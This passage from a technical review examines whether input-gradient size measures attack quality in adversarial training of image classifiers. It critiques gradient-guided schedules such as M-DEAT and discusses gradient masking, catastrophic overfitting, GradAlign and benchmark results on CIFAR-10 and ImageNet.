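Doubling the first model's weights doubles its slope and leaves its decisions unchanged, but lowers the gradient at x' to 2.38. With four times the weights the gradient is 0.72, almost as small as in the second model, and with eight times the weights it is 0.03. Someone who saw only the gradients at x' could not tell the rescaled model from the one whose safe radius is two and a half times as large. The loss at x' would not help, because it falls too. As long as the attacked input is still on the correct side of the boundary, larger weights reduce the adversarial training loss, so training favors them unless weight decay or another penalty limits their growth.

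Halving the weights also lowers the gradient, from 2.69 to 1.89. In this model the gradient norm at x' is largest when the attacked margin is about 1.28, and scaling the logits up or down from there reduces it. So either larger or smaller logits can cause a rise or a fall in the gradient.

Measuring the gradient at the clean input x makes the problem worse. Doubling the weights cuts the gradient norm from 1.19 to 0.36 at x but only from 2.69 to 2.38 at x'. The attack moves the input towards the boundary, where the error probability q is higher and varies less with the scale of the weights. If the attack succeeds, the true class has probability at most ½, so q is at least ½ and the loss gradient is at least half as large as the averaged slope of the logit differences. With ε = 0.3, for example, the attack takes the first model's margin to −1, and the gradient norm at x' is 7.3. Doubling the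 weights raises the norm to 17.6, which reflects the growth in slope. Wang and colleagues report a training accuracy only slightly above 40% during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If that figure refers to the adversarial examples used in training, q was at least ½ for most of them.

With several classes there is another reason to use x'. The loss gradient weights each rival class's slope by that class's probability, so a steep rival with a low probability at the clean input adds only a small fraction of its slope. Suppose that rival A's logit trails the true class's by 2 and gains on it with slope 1, while rival B's trails by 5 and gains with slope 100, and that the two differences depend on separate pixels. At the clean input, B has a probability of only 0.006, and the gradient norm of the loss is 0.71. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 raises B's logit difference from −5 to 5, which raises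 its probability to 0.99 and the gradient norm to 99.

Dividing the gradient norm by the error probability, as in the section on lower bounds, removes the effect of confidence. In the table, the result is exactly the slope, ‖w‖₁, for every model, and it doubles when the weights do. The slope alone still does not measure robustness, which depends on the ratio of margin to slope. Finlay and colleagues propose a similar ratio, (ℓ₀ − f(x))/‖∇f(x)‖₁, as an estimate of the smallest successful perturbation. This estimate is still sensitive to the scale of the weights because it uses the loss instead of the margin. With ℓ₀ = log 2, it gives 0.47 for the first model and 1.88 after the weights double, although the true distance is 0.2 in both cases.

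Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence by dividing all its logits by a number T, chosen to make the predicted probabilities match the observed accuracy. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show in *LiST* that this leaves the certified radius unchanged. Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training, however, changes what the network learns. In their experiments, networks trained under different limits were best calibrated at a constant of about 32, but a network trained with constant 1 was best calibrated when they multiplied its logits by only about 1.85 after training.

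Defensive distillation, an early defence, failed against later attacks for a related reason. As Helland and VanHoudnos describe it, the method trains one network at a raised softmax temperature, which makes its outputs smoother, and then trains a second network on those outputs at the same temperature. Finlay and Oberman explain that a high temperature can shrink gradients without improving robustness because it pushes all class probabilities towards the same value, so the gap ℓ₀ − f(x) closes as the gradient shrinks. As the temperature approaches zero, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 instead, and the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

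### Gradient masking

Rescaling does not change the direction of each logit's gradient, so it does not affect an attacker who works with the logits. In other networks, the gradient poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the term gradient masking for defences that make a network's gradients less useful to an attacker, whether or not the designer intended this. Such a network resists gradient-based attacks but often remains vulnerable to others.

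*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Gradients can be missing or wrong because part of the network is not differentiable, as with Goodfellow's rounding step. They can be random because the network makes random choices when it classifies an image. They can also vanish or explode, becoming too small or too large for an attack to use.

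Masking undermines both the gradient measurement and the usual check on it, because PGD follows the same gradients whose size is in question. If they are close to zero or point in useless directions, PGD finds a poor x'. The network then appears accurate under attack and the gradient at that x' may well be small, so the two measurements agree but are both wrong. Masking also invalidates the damage argument, because the loss can rise steeply between points where the gradient is small, which makes the loss non-convex and l_xx large or infinite.

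The 2018 paper lists signs of masking, most of which come from comparing attacks that ought to differ in strength:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients, succeed more often than white-box attacks, which do.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although it could replace the whole image.
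- Random sampling in the ε-ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack found none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports all five checks for an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy was 43.65% against 20-step PGD, 76.31% against a single-step attack, and 59.17% against adversarial examples made on a separate network. Accuracy fell from 43.65% at ε = 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255, and 0% at 64/255. It was also 0% at ε = 255/255. For images on which PGD had failed, testing 100 random points in the ball produced no adversarial example.

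The network passes, but some of these tests are easy. Random steps barely change the margin when there are thousands of pixels, so 100 of them would rarely find an adversarial example even if one existed. The 33-point gap between one step and twenty is harder to interpret. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a large gap between reasonable single-step attacks and other attacks as an additional sign, because it suggests that the gradient at the starting point does not give a useful direction. But a single PGD step usually covers only part of the budget, and if this one did, the gap may only reflect the smaller perturbation.

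Passing every check does not rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence shows none of the five signs of masking, but an attack that averages the gradient over many random runs defeats it, so most of its apparent robustness came from masking. That attack exploits randomness, which an ordinary adversarially trained network lacks at test time, but researchers use the same checks on both kinds of defence.

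Wang and colleagues' results pass the first check. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with their gradient-guided schedule was 49.84% accurate against FGSM and 43.38% accurate against 100-step PGD. Its accuracy was 43.36% against an attack that uses the margin instead of cross-entropy, so saturation of the softmax alone is unlikely to have been weakening PGD. But all three attacks follow gradients, so results from black-box attacks, or attacks that use only the network's decisions, would be better evidence that the gradients were accurate.

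### Comparing epochs of one training run

A defender of the measure can reply that Wang and colleagues compare only epochs of the same run, with the same architecture, images, loss function and ε. The factor 2ε|x| in their theorem therefore cancels, and differences between datasets and image sizes do not affect the comparison. Image size would matter in a comparison between networks, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that at initialisation the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of input entries.

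The adversarial examples change from one epoch to the next. For linear classifiers, *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* shows that the best ℓ∞ attack changes abruptly whenever a weight changes sign, because the corresponding pixel moves from one limit of its range to the other. In a deep network, two successive values of l_X can also come from gradients at different points in the ball. If the algorithm adds attack steps between the two epochs, the attack quality also changes.

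The scale of the logits also changes during a training run. Suppose the weight vector w of the first logistic model reaches its final direction early, and training then only increases its length. When w is 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its original length, the gradient norm at x' is 1.89, 2.69, 2.38 and 0.72, respectively. The loss at x' falls throughout. The gradient norm would suggest that training first reduces robustness and then improves it, but the safe radius stays at 0.2.

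Wang and colleagues recorded l_X while training on CIFAR-10 with several methods, and it did not always fall as the network became more robust. With seven-step PGD, and with FREE, a method that updates the weights and the perturbation together, they report that the quality of the training examples gradually decreased as robustness improved. They judge quality by l_X, where smaller is better, so l_X must have risen. With one-step training from a random start, l_X stayed roughly level after the first epoch, although they report that robust accuracy grew steadily. If smaller gradients meant more benefit from training, l_X would have fallen in all these cases.

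One explanation is that the network has to steepen its logits to classify anything. A network with constant logits has zero gradient and no useful accuracy. As the network learns, the slopes grow, and robustness improves if the margins grow faster than the slopes. If the error probability at x' fell as robust accuracy rose, the logit slopes must have grown by more than l_X did. The recorded sums cannot confirm this because they do not separate confidence from slope.

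The start of training fits the claim better. In the gradient-guided method, the first epoch uses clean images with random perturbations, and l_X is high. It drops sharply once training includes adversarial examples. A penalty on the gradient should cause such a drop, but the inputs at which the gradients are measured change at the same time.

Masking can also begin partway through training. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* counts this as a form of masking. When Wang and colleagues induced it with a step size of 12/255, l_X began to rise sharply at epoch 23, as robustness collapsed. Comparing epochs revealed the failure, but through a rise in the gradient rather than the small values that masking often produces. This supports treating a sudden jump as a warning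 sign. It is weaker evidence about gradual changes, and the claim about the benefit of training concerns gradual changes.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a further problem that no choice of epochs avoids. They trained networks with PGD at several strengths on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. During training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. From about epoch 40, the cross-entropy on the test set also rose, even though the test error kept falling, and vulnerability to attack closely followed the cross-entropy. Someone who looked only at the training gradients would have concluded that the networks were becoming more robust, when they were becoming more vulnerable on new images.

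Those gradients came from clean images, so the result may not carry over unchanged to l_X, which uses adversarial examples. But l_X is also computed only from training images, which the network is fitted to. Computing the same sum on a fixed set of held-out images would test for the problem. This would require a separate attack on those images at each epoch, whereas l_X reuses gradients that the training algorithm has already computed.

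## Steering adversarial training by gradient size

Wang and colleagues' training algorithm strengthens the attack when the gradient sum l_X rises, and a separate rule of theirs stops one-step training when l_X surges. The algorithm reached robustness similar to that of slower methods in less time, but in short runs a fixed schedule and plain one-step training did almost as well. The surge in l_X at catastrophic overfitting is a clearer signal, and a later experiment also found it.

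### Replaying each batch

Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training (DEAT) builds on FREE, which trains on each mini-batch several times in a row. In each of these replays, one backward pass gives the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the input. The algorithm updates the weights with the weight gradient and moves the perturbation by a step α along the sign of the input gradient, clipping it to stay within ε. A mini-batch with r replays therefore takes r backward passes. PGD-7, ordinary training against seven-step PGD, needs eight backward passes for a single weight update.

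FREE keeps the number of replays, r, fixed throughout training. Wang and colleagues found that robustness grew unevenly with eight replays, which they attribute to forgetting when the network trains too often on the same mini-batch. DEAT starts at r = 1, so the network trains on each mini-batch before any attack step, and increases r later.

Two versions use manual criteria. DEAT-3 adds a replay every three epochs, and DEAT-40% adds one whenever the training accuracy exceeds 40%. The magnitude-guided version, M-DEAT, uses l_X:

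1. After the first epoch, r rises from 1 to 2.
2. At the end of the second epoch, the algorithm sets a threshold of γ·l_X, where γ is 1 or 1.01.
3. In every later epoch, if l_X exceeds the threshold, r rises by one and the threshold becomes γ times the new l_X.

Suppose γ = 1.01 and l_X is 100 in the second epoch, so the threshold is 101. If the next four values of l_X are 100.5, 103, 102 and 105, the algorithm adds a replay after 103 and raises the threshold to 104.03, then adds another replay after 105.

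The rule never lowers r, and it compares l_X only with earlier values from the same run. If the attack with two replays is too weak but l_X stays level, M-DEAT keeps using that attack.

### Which gradient enters the sum

M-DEAT computes l_X by adding up the norms of gradients that the attack has already computed, so l_X takes almost no extra computation. But the last of these gradients is computed before the last attack step. In each replay, M-DEAT computes the gradient at the current perturbed images, updates the weights and then moves the perturbation. It adds the gradient's norm to l_X only after the final replay, when both the weights and the perturbation have changed.

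The late change in the perturbation does no harm in M-DEAT, because the next mini-batch starts from a fresh perturbation. The network never trains on the result of the last step, and the recorded gradient belongs to the last images it did train on. The change in the weights matters more. With 50,000 training images and mini-batches of 128, l_X adds up gradients from 391 successive versions of the network, so it describes the whole epoch rather than any single network. Raising r from 2 to 3 can also change l_X even if the network stays the same, because the recorded gradient then comes after two attack steps instead of one.

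In PGD training, the weights stay fixed during the attack, and the network then trains on the final adversarial example. The recorded gradient comes from one step before that example, so with a one-step attack, l_X does not use adversarial examples. For instance, U-FGSM, as Wang and colleagues call it, starts at a random point in the ε-ball and takes one FGSM step, and the only input gradient in its pseudo-code is the one at the random point. The backward pass that updates the weights could also return the input gradient at the final example with little extra computation.

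### Ten-epoch runs

The first experiments speed up training with a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic. Wang and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet 18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, for 10 epochs with FREE and PGD-7, 12 with DEAT-3 and 11 with the other versions of DEAT. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds. CW-20 is a 20-step attack on the margin instead of the cross-entropy. The number after FREE is r.

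| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-FGSM | 78.45 | 43.86 | 43.04 | 5.6 |
| DEAT-3 | 80.09 | 42.94 | 42.26 | 5.8 |
| DEAT-40% | 79.52 | 42.81 | 42.08 | 5.6 |
| M-DEAT | 79.88 | 43.38 | 43.36 | 6.0 |
| FREE-4 | 78.46 | 43.97 | 43.16 | 7.8 |
| FREE-8 | 74.56 | 44.11 | 42.49 | 15.7 |
| PGD-7 | 70.90 | 43.17 | 41.01 | 15.1 |

M-DEAT matches PGD-7 in well under half the time, but DEAT-3 does nearly as well without using gradient size to steer training. M-DEAT scores 0.44 points higher than DEAT-3 against PGD-100 and 1.10 points higher against CW-20. The two used almost the same amount of computation. At FREE-4's rate of 40 passes over the data in 7.8 minutes, M-DEAT's training time corresponds to about 31 passes, compared with 30 for DEAT-3.

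M-DEAT also beat DEAT-3 on a Wide-ResNet 34, by 0.88 points against PGD-100 and 0.66 against CW-20, and took 4% more time. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.44 and 0.22 points, and it took 27% more time. M-DEAT made small gains in all six comparisons, which suggests a real benefit, though some of it may come from the extra computation, and the tables don't show how much the results varied between seeds.

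U-FGSM never strengthens its attack, which makes it a harder comparison for M-DEAT. On both CIFAR-10 networks, U-FGSM did better than M-DEAT against PGD-100 and slightly worse against CW-20, and it took less time. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.16 and 0.15 points behind M-DEAT but took 79% as long. These results give little evidence that adding attack steps helps in runs this short.

l_X does not enter the loss. A fixed schedule with the same values of r would train exactly the same network from the same seed, so the signal can help only by finding a good schedule without a search. That is still useful, since Wang and colleagues had to lower the accuracy threshold of DEAT-40% to 20% for CIFAR-100. They say that M-DEAT needs no manual adjustment, but they set γ to 1 for one architecture and 1.01 for the other. The step size matters too. Steps of 14/255 gave slightly better robustness than the chosen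 10/255 at a much higher cost. A proper test would compare M-DEAT with several fixed schedules of equal cost, and DEAT-3 is only one.

### Fifty-epoch runs

In the standard setting, Wang and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, lowering the learning rate after epochs 25 and 40. They kept the checkpoint that was most accurate against 20-step PGD on a validation set. They also added the l_X rule to the multi-step methods PGD training, TRADES and MART. The last two replace the cross-entropy with other losses. In these M+ variants, the rule sets the number of attack steps, starting from one.

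| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-FGSM | 81.99 | 45.77 | 45.74 | 40.3 |
| M-DEAT | 84.57 | 47.81 | 47.58 | 100.5 |
| FREE-6 | 82.49 | 48.16 | 47.42 | 122.4 |
| PGD-7 | 80.07 | 49.03 | 47.95 | 158.8 |
| M+PGD | 80.82 | 49.12 | 48.13 | 144.1 |
| TRADES | 79.39 | 51.48 | 48.89 | 456.2 |
| M+TRADES | 80.26 | 51.19 | 48.57 | 336.1 |
| MART | 75.59 | 54.23 | 48.60 | 147.7 |
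| M+MART | 83.64 | 48.98 | 45.88 | 52.1 |

The results favor M-DEAT more when training is longer. Its robust accuracy is about 2 points higher than U-FGSM's, but it takes two and a half times as long to train. It trains in 37% less time than PGD-7 and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher, but its accuracy is 1.2 points lower against PGD-100 and 0.4 points lower against CW-20. FREE-6 does better than M-DEAT against PGD-100 in Wang and colleagues' results, although they write that M-DEAT beats FREE-6 on all tests.

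M+PGD matches PGD-7 in 9% less time. It saves steps only early in training. Later it reaches the cap the researchers set and runs as many steps as PGD-7, and the two loss curves almost coincide. Its step size also starts at 10/255, while the paper's default for attacks is 2/255, so the schedule may not be the only difference between the two methods. M+TRADES saves 26% and loses about 0.3 points against both attacks.

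The MART variant is the clearest failure. Training time fell by 65%, but accuracy fell by 5.3 points against PGD-100 and 2.7 against CW-20. U-FGSM takes 40 minutes with one attack step per mini-batch, so M+MART could not have taken many extra steps in its 52 minutes, which suggests that l_X rarely crossed its threshold. Shortening the attacks in another way, by stopping each one soon after it succeeds, also lowered MART's accuracy against PGD-100 by 5.4 points. MART seems to require strong attacks, and the rule cannot detect that the initial attack is too weak.

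According to the introduction of the 2021 paper, the strategy cuts the time of existing methods by up to 60%. Of these variants, only M+MART came close to that reduction.

The revised paper adds experiments on ImageNet. On their code page, Wang and colleagues report efficiency gains of up to 34% for ImageNet models and up to 40% for CIFAR-10 models, but they don't give the corresponding accuracies there. In the revised abstract, they describe the accelerated methods as similar in robustness to the originals. The maximum gains don't show how the strategy usually performs, and M+MART illustrates why time savings need to be reported with the corresponding accuracy.

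### The surge at catastrophic overfitting

The main risk of one-step training is catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to almost zero while the network stays accurate against the one-step attack it trains on. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually. It also finds that during catastrophic overfitting the network loses almost all the features it had learned to share between classes.

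One-step training can miss high loss inside the ball. Suppose that, along the attack direction, the loss is 0.1 at the clean image, 5 halfway to the edge of the ball and 0.1 again at the edge. An FGSM step goes to the edge, where the loss is no higher than at the clean image, so training on that point leaves the peak uncorrected. An attack with smaller steps can stop halfway, at the peak. With ε = 8/255, the loss climbs by 4.9 over a distance of 4/255, so its Lipschitz constant in the ball is at least 312. A random starting point probably lands on one of the steep sides of the peak, which would explain why the gradient sum under U-FGSM rises when the network collapses.

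The surge of l_X at epoch 23, as the collapse began, occurred in a 30-epoch run with a constant learning rate. Wang and colleagues used steps of 12/255 because Wong, Rice and Kolter had found that U-FGSM collapses with steps larger than 10/255. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) observed the same pattern on a Wide-ResNet 28-10. When they trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, the gradient norm rose as the collapse began. With Euclidean perturbations of length 32/255, they found no collapse and no rise in the gradient norm.

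That contrast may be due as much to the size of the perturbations as to the norm. An FGSM perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 14 times the length used in the Euclidean runs.

### Early stopping

Wong, Rice and Kolter guard against the collapse by saving a batch of training images, attacking it with five-step PGD during training and stopping when the network fails. Wang and colleagues replace this check with the rate of change of l_X. At epoch t they compute

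Rᵗ = (l_Xᵗ − l_Xᵗ⁻²) / 2

and stop if Rᵗ exceeds 1.5·Rᵗ⁻¹. They compared the two methods at four step sizes, all large enough to risk a collapse, with five random seeds each. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Step size | Gradient rule: PGD-100 | PGD check: PGD-100 | Gradient rule: last epoch | PGD check: last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | 41.80 ± 0.7 | 40.47 ± 2.4 | 19.4 ± 4 | 23 ± 2 |
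| 14/255 | 41.07 ± 0.8 | 40.77 ± 1.1 | 17.8 ± 2 | 17.4 ± 2 |
| 16/255 | 40.64 ± 0.6 | 40.98 ± 0.5 | 15.4 ± 1 | 15.6 ± 1 |
| 18/255 | 40.90 ± 0.9 | 39.35 ± 4.2 | 15.8 ± 2 | 16.6 ± 2 |

The two rules are about equally good on average. The gradient rule gave more consistent results at 12/255 and 18/255, where the PGD check probably let some runs go on too long. The gradient rule's clean accuracy was lower at every step size, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Replacing the PGD check saves little computation, because the check attacks only one batch. At 12/255 the runs took 0.84 and 0.88 minutes per epoch, so most of the four-minute difference in total time comes from stopping earlier.

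When l_X is falling, the printed rule can stop a run in which nothing is wrong. If l_X takes the values 100, 98, 96 and 94 in successive epochs, R is −2 twice in a row. Since −2 is greater than 1.5 × (−2) = −3, the rule stops the run. The reported runs lasted at least 15 epochs, so either l_X rarely fell in them or the code contains a further condition. The experiment also includes no step size known to be safe, so it does not measure false alarms.

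Early stopping rescues a run but does not prevent the problem. The rescued networks reached about 41% accuracy against PGD-100, while U-FGSM reached 43.86% in the ten-epoch runs and 45.77% in the fifty-epoch runs.

### Rising sums in healthy training

M-DEAT strengthens its attack when l_X rises, and the early-stopping rule ends training when l_X surges. But l_X also rose under PGD-7 and FREE while the networks became more robust, so the direction of l_X alone is not enough to judge whether training is going well.

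Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to using the same attack in every epoch while the network improves. l_X stayed roughly level in M-DEAT and U-FGSM, the two more efficient methods, so they conclude that efficient training requires keeping the training examples at a certain quality.

The pattern fits that conclusion, but it comes from only four methods, which also differ in how many attack steps they take and how often they update the weights. M-DEAT adds replays whenever l_X rises, so a steady l_X may be a result of that rule rather than a cause of M-DEAT's efficiency. A steady l_X is also not necessary for robustness, since FREE-4 and FREE-8 were both more robust to PGD-100 than M-DEAT at the end of the ten-epoch runs.

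One could test this interpretation with the first-order stationary condition. If the gain that the attacks missed stayed constant under PGD-7 while l_X rose, the attacks would be as good as before and only the loss would have become steeper.

### Gradient alignment and later remedies

In 2020 Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size. It adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to

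1 − cos(∇f(x), ∇f(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation in the ε-ball and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are parallel, in which case a single FGSM step points the right way at both inputs. It does not depend on the scale of the gradient. For the logistic classifier of the earlier sections, the gradient is always parallel to the weight vector, so the penalty is zero whatever the scale of the weights, but l_X changes with that scale.

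Mehouachi and Jabari connect alignment with curvature. In the Euclidean norm, they show that where the loss is locally convex, the best perturbation of length ε satisfies

δ = ε ∇f(x + δ) / ‖∇f(x + δ)‖₂.

One can look for a solution by starting at δ = 0 and repeatedly inserting the current δ on the right-hand side. The first round gives the one-step attack. If the gradient at the resulting input is parallel to the gradient at x, the next round changes nothing and one step is enough. More generally, the iteration converges if

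K = 2ε‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖₂

is below 1, where ‖∇²f‖ is the size of the Hessian. With ε = 0.03, a Hessian of size 10 and a gradient of size 1, K is 0.6. If the gradient halves and the curvature stays the same, K becomes 1.2 and the guarantee fails. So a smaller gradient can make one-step attacks less reliable, which is the opposite of treating a small gradient as a sign of success.

They trace the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. The gradients (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an ℓ1 norm of 4, so they add the same amount to l_X. FGSM moves exactly along the second gradient, but a perturbation that changes every pixel by the same amount is at an angle of 60 degrees to the first. To prevent the collapse, they measure this concentration and use ℓp perturbations, with a lower p when the gradient is more concentrated. At p = 2 the attack moves along the gradient, and as p grows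 it approaches FGSM.

In tests with a fixed p, low values prevented the collapse but gave less robustness, while values of 32 or more delayed the collapse but did not rule it out. On CIFAR-10, the best results came from p between about 16 and 32. Part of the effect may come from weaker attacks, since with p = 32 and a gradient spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, each value moves by only 0.78ε.

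*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a trigger hidden in its input. In its experiments, an ℓ2 penalty on the weights did not prevent a late collapse, which matters for l_X because smaller weights tend to mean smaller gradients. Clipping unusually large weights helped for a time, but the collapse could return at any point, whereas the paper's own method stayed stable.

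Other remedies change where the one-step attack starts. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used the same architectures and training settings to reimplement more than twenty fast methods, but not DEAT. Their CIFAR-10 results come from a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with three seeds. FGSM-RS is their name for FGSM from a random start. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the ε-ball, and LIET removes label information during training. AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning.

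| Method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 48.27 ± 5.33 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07 ± 0.28 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 52.87 ± 0.29 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| LIET | 55.97 ± 0.19 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| FREE | 48.83 ± 0.26 | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 1,979 |
| PGD | 46.31 ± 0.10 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 54.17 ± 0.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

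The large spread for FGSM-RS suggests that it is still prone to collapse. GradAlign is stable, but differentiating its penalty makes it almost three times as slow as N-FGSM, which is equally robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with larger images and 200 classes, GradAlign took longer than the PGD training it is meant to replace. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.87%, slightly above the 17.04% of plain PGD training but below the 19.77% of PGD training with averaged weights. Using the cosine only to monitor training would take just one or two extra backward passes on a sample of images, and unlike l_X, the cosine would not change with the scale of the logits. Adding more noise at the start of the attack seems to prevent collapse as well as GradAlign does, with less computation.

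### PGD accuracy and AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues tested only with attacks that follow gradients. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, has since become a standard test and includes an attack that uses no gradients. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, every method had lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack than under PGD-50, by 2 to 15 points.

The size of the drop depends on the training method, so the ranking of methods can change. FREE is 2.5 points ahead of plain PGD training under PGD-50 but level with it under AutoAttack. LIET beats PGD training with averaged weights under PGD-50 but loses to it under AutoAttack. M-DEAT's differences from DEAT-3 (0.44 points) and PGD-7 (1.2 points) are small enough that they could also disappear or change sign.

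MART leads PGD-7 by 5.2 points against PGD-100 but by only 0.65 against CW-20, so most of its apparent advantage depends on the attack using the cross-entropy loss. The gap between M-DEAT and PGD-7 is also smaller against CW-20 than against PGD-100. If AutoAttack gave a similar result, M-DEAT's time saving would come with a smaller loss of robustness than the PGD-100 figures suggest.

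## Measured gradients and constants in adversarially trained networks

Several groups independent of Wang and colleagues have measured slope, curvature and robustness on the same networks. They found that adversarially trained networks are far less steep than ordinary ones. But among networks that already have some robustness, the less steep network is sometimes less robust. Almost every measured slope is a lower bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant.

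### Slopes found by searching the ball

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched the ε-ball around each test image x for the input x' with the largest ratio

‖F(x') − F(x)‖₁ / ‖x' − x‖∞

and averaged these ratios over the test set. They searched with PGD, so each ratio is a lower estimate of the constant anchored at x. The outputs F(x) are presumably the logits. An ordinary network's average ratio of 425.71 corresponds to a total change of about 13 over a perturbation of 0.031, whereas two sets of class probabilities can differ by at most 2.

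The table gives their results for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, about 8/255. LLR is a penalty that makes the loss more nearly linear around each image. TRADES penalises the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images, with weight β. Accuracies are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
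| Gradient penalty | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 |
| LLR | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 |
| Adversarial | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 |

Adversarial training lowered the ratio by a factor of 16 and the gradient penalty by a factor of 15, but the gradient penalty gave only half the robust accuracy. LLR was slightly more robust than the gradient penalty, although its ratio was more than three times as high. The mismatch between the ratio and robust accuracy was larger on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, with ε = 0.005. TRADES with β = 1 had a ratio of 2,145 and a robust accuracy of 79.89%, compared with 887 and 62.07% for the gradient penalty.

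Margins probably explain much of this. With a ratio of 28.53, a perturbation of size 0.031 changes the ten logits by a total of about 0.88. In the gradient-penalised network, the attack turned correct predictions into wrong ones for about 59% of the test images, so many of these images must have had margins below about 0.9, unless the search missed much steeper slopes. The penalty may have shrunk the logits and their slopes together, as in the rescaled logistic models. The ratio also counts changes that raise all the logits equally, which cannot alter a prediction.

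The gradient penalty failed on the training images too. Adding the gap Yang and colleagues report between training and test accuracy under attack to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy under attack of about 25% for the penalty and 93% for adversarial training. So the adversarially trained network lost most of its robustness on new images.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a very high local constant implies vulnerability, but that lowering the constant brings diminishing returns. On handwritten digits, a small network trained with TRADES at β = 6 had a ratio of 2.87 and a robust accuracy of 93.68%, while the same network with adversarial training had a ratio of 8.84 and a robust accuracy of 97.21%. They attribute the lower accuracy under TRADES to underfitting, since a larger network did best with β = 6.

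*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports a similar exception. Adversarial methods had smaller empirical ratios than ordinary training, but on CIFAR-100 the paper's own method had a relatively large ratio and the highest accuracy at the inputs where the ratio was largest. The paper calls its ratio an upper Lipschitz constant, but it too is a lower estimate of the constant.

### Gradient penalties with smooth activations

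Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better results from a gradient penalty. They trained a Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 f(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇f(x)‖₁,

where ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the network's inputs. With both weights equal to 1, this would be the first-order approximation to the adversarial loss. The network saw only clean images during training. The table compares its accuracy with that of a Swin-B trained adversarially with three PGD steps. Both started from a network pretrained on clean images.

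| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At ε = 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and each training step took 63% as long. The accuracy gap widened with ε, as expected from a first-order approximation, but stayed below 10 points up to ε = 32/255 in tests with 100-step PGD. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result.

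The main condition is a smooth activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, smooth functions with a similar shape, and briefly retrained it. They then trained each version with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training, using the same settings. They ran AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
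|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

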